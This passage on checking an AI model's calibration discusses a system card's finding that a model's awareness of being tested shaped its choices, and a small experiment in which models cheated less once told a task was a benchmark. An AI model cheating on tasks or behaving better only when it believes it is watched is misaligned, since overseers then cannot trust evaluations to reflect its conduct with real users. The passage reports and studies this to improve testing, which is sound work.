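The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in a biology exercise, meaning that it overestimated how new some ideas were (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). This is a looser sense of calibration, since the remark criticises the model's scientific judgement and involves no probabilities that could be compared with outcomes.

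The same card raises a problem for all the checks. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked a specific choice the model made to its recognition that it was being tested, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little indication of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

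A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could cheat on and added one sentence saying it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task about cheating, so it may not apply to confidence.

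A developer can test for the same effect by running some of the pressured questions with and without such a sentence. If calibration is much better with the sentence, the checks probably overstate how well the model will do with real users. Similar results in both runs would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may recognise the questions as a test without being told.
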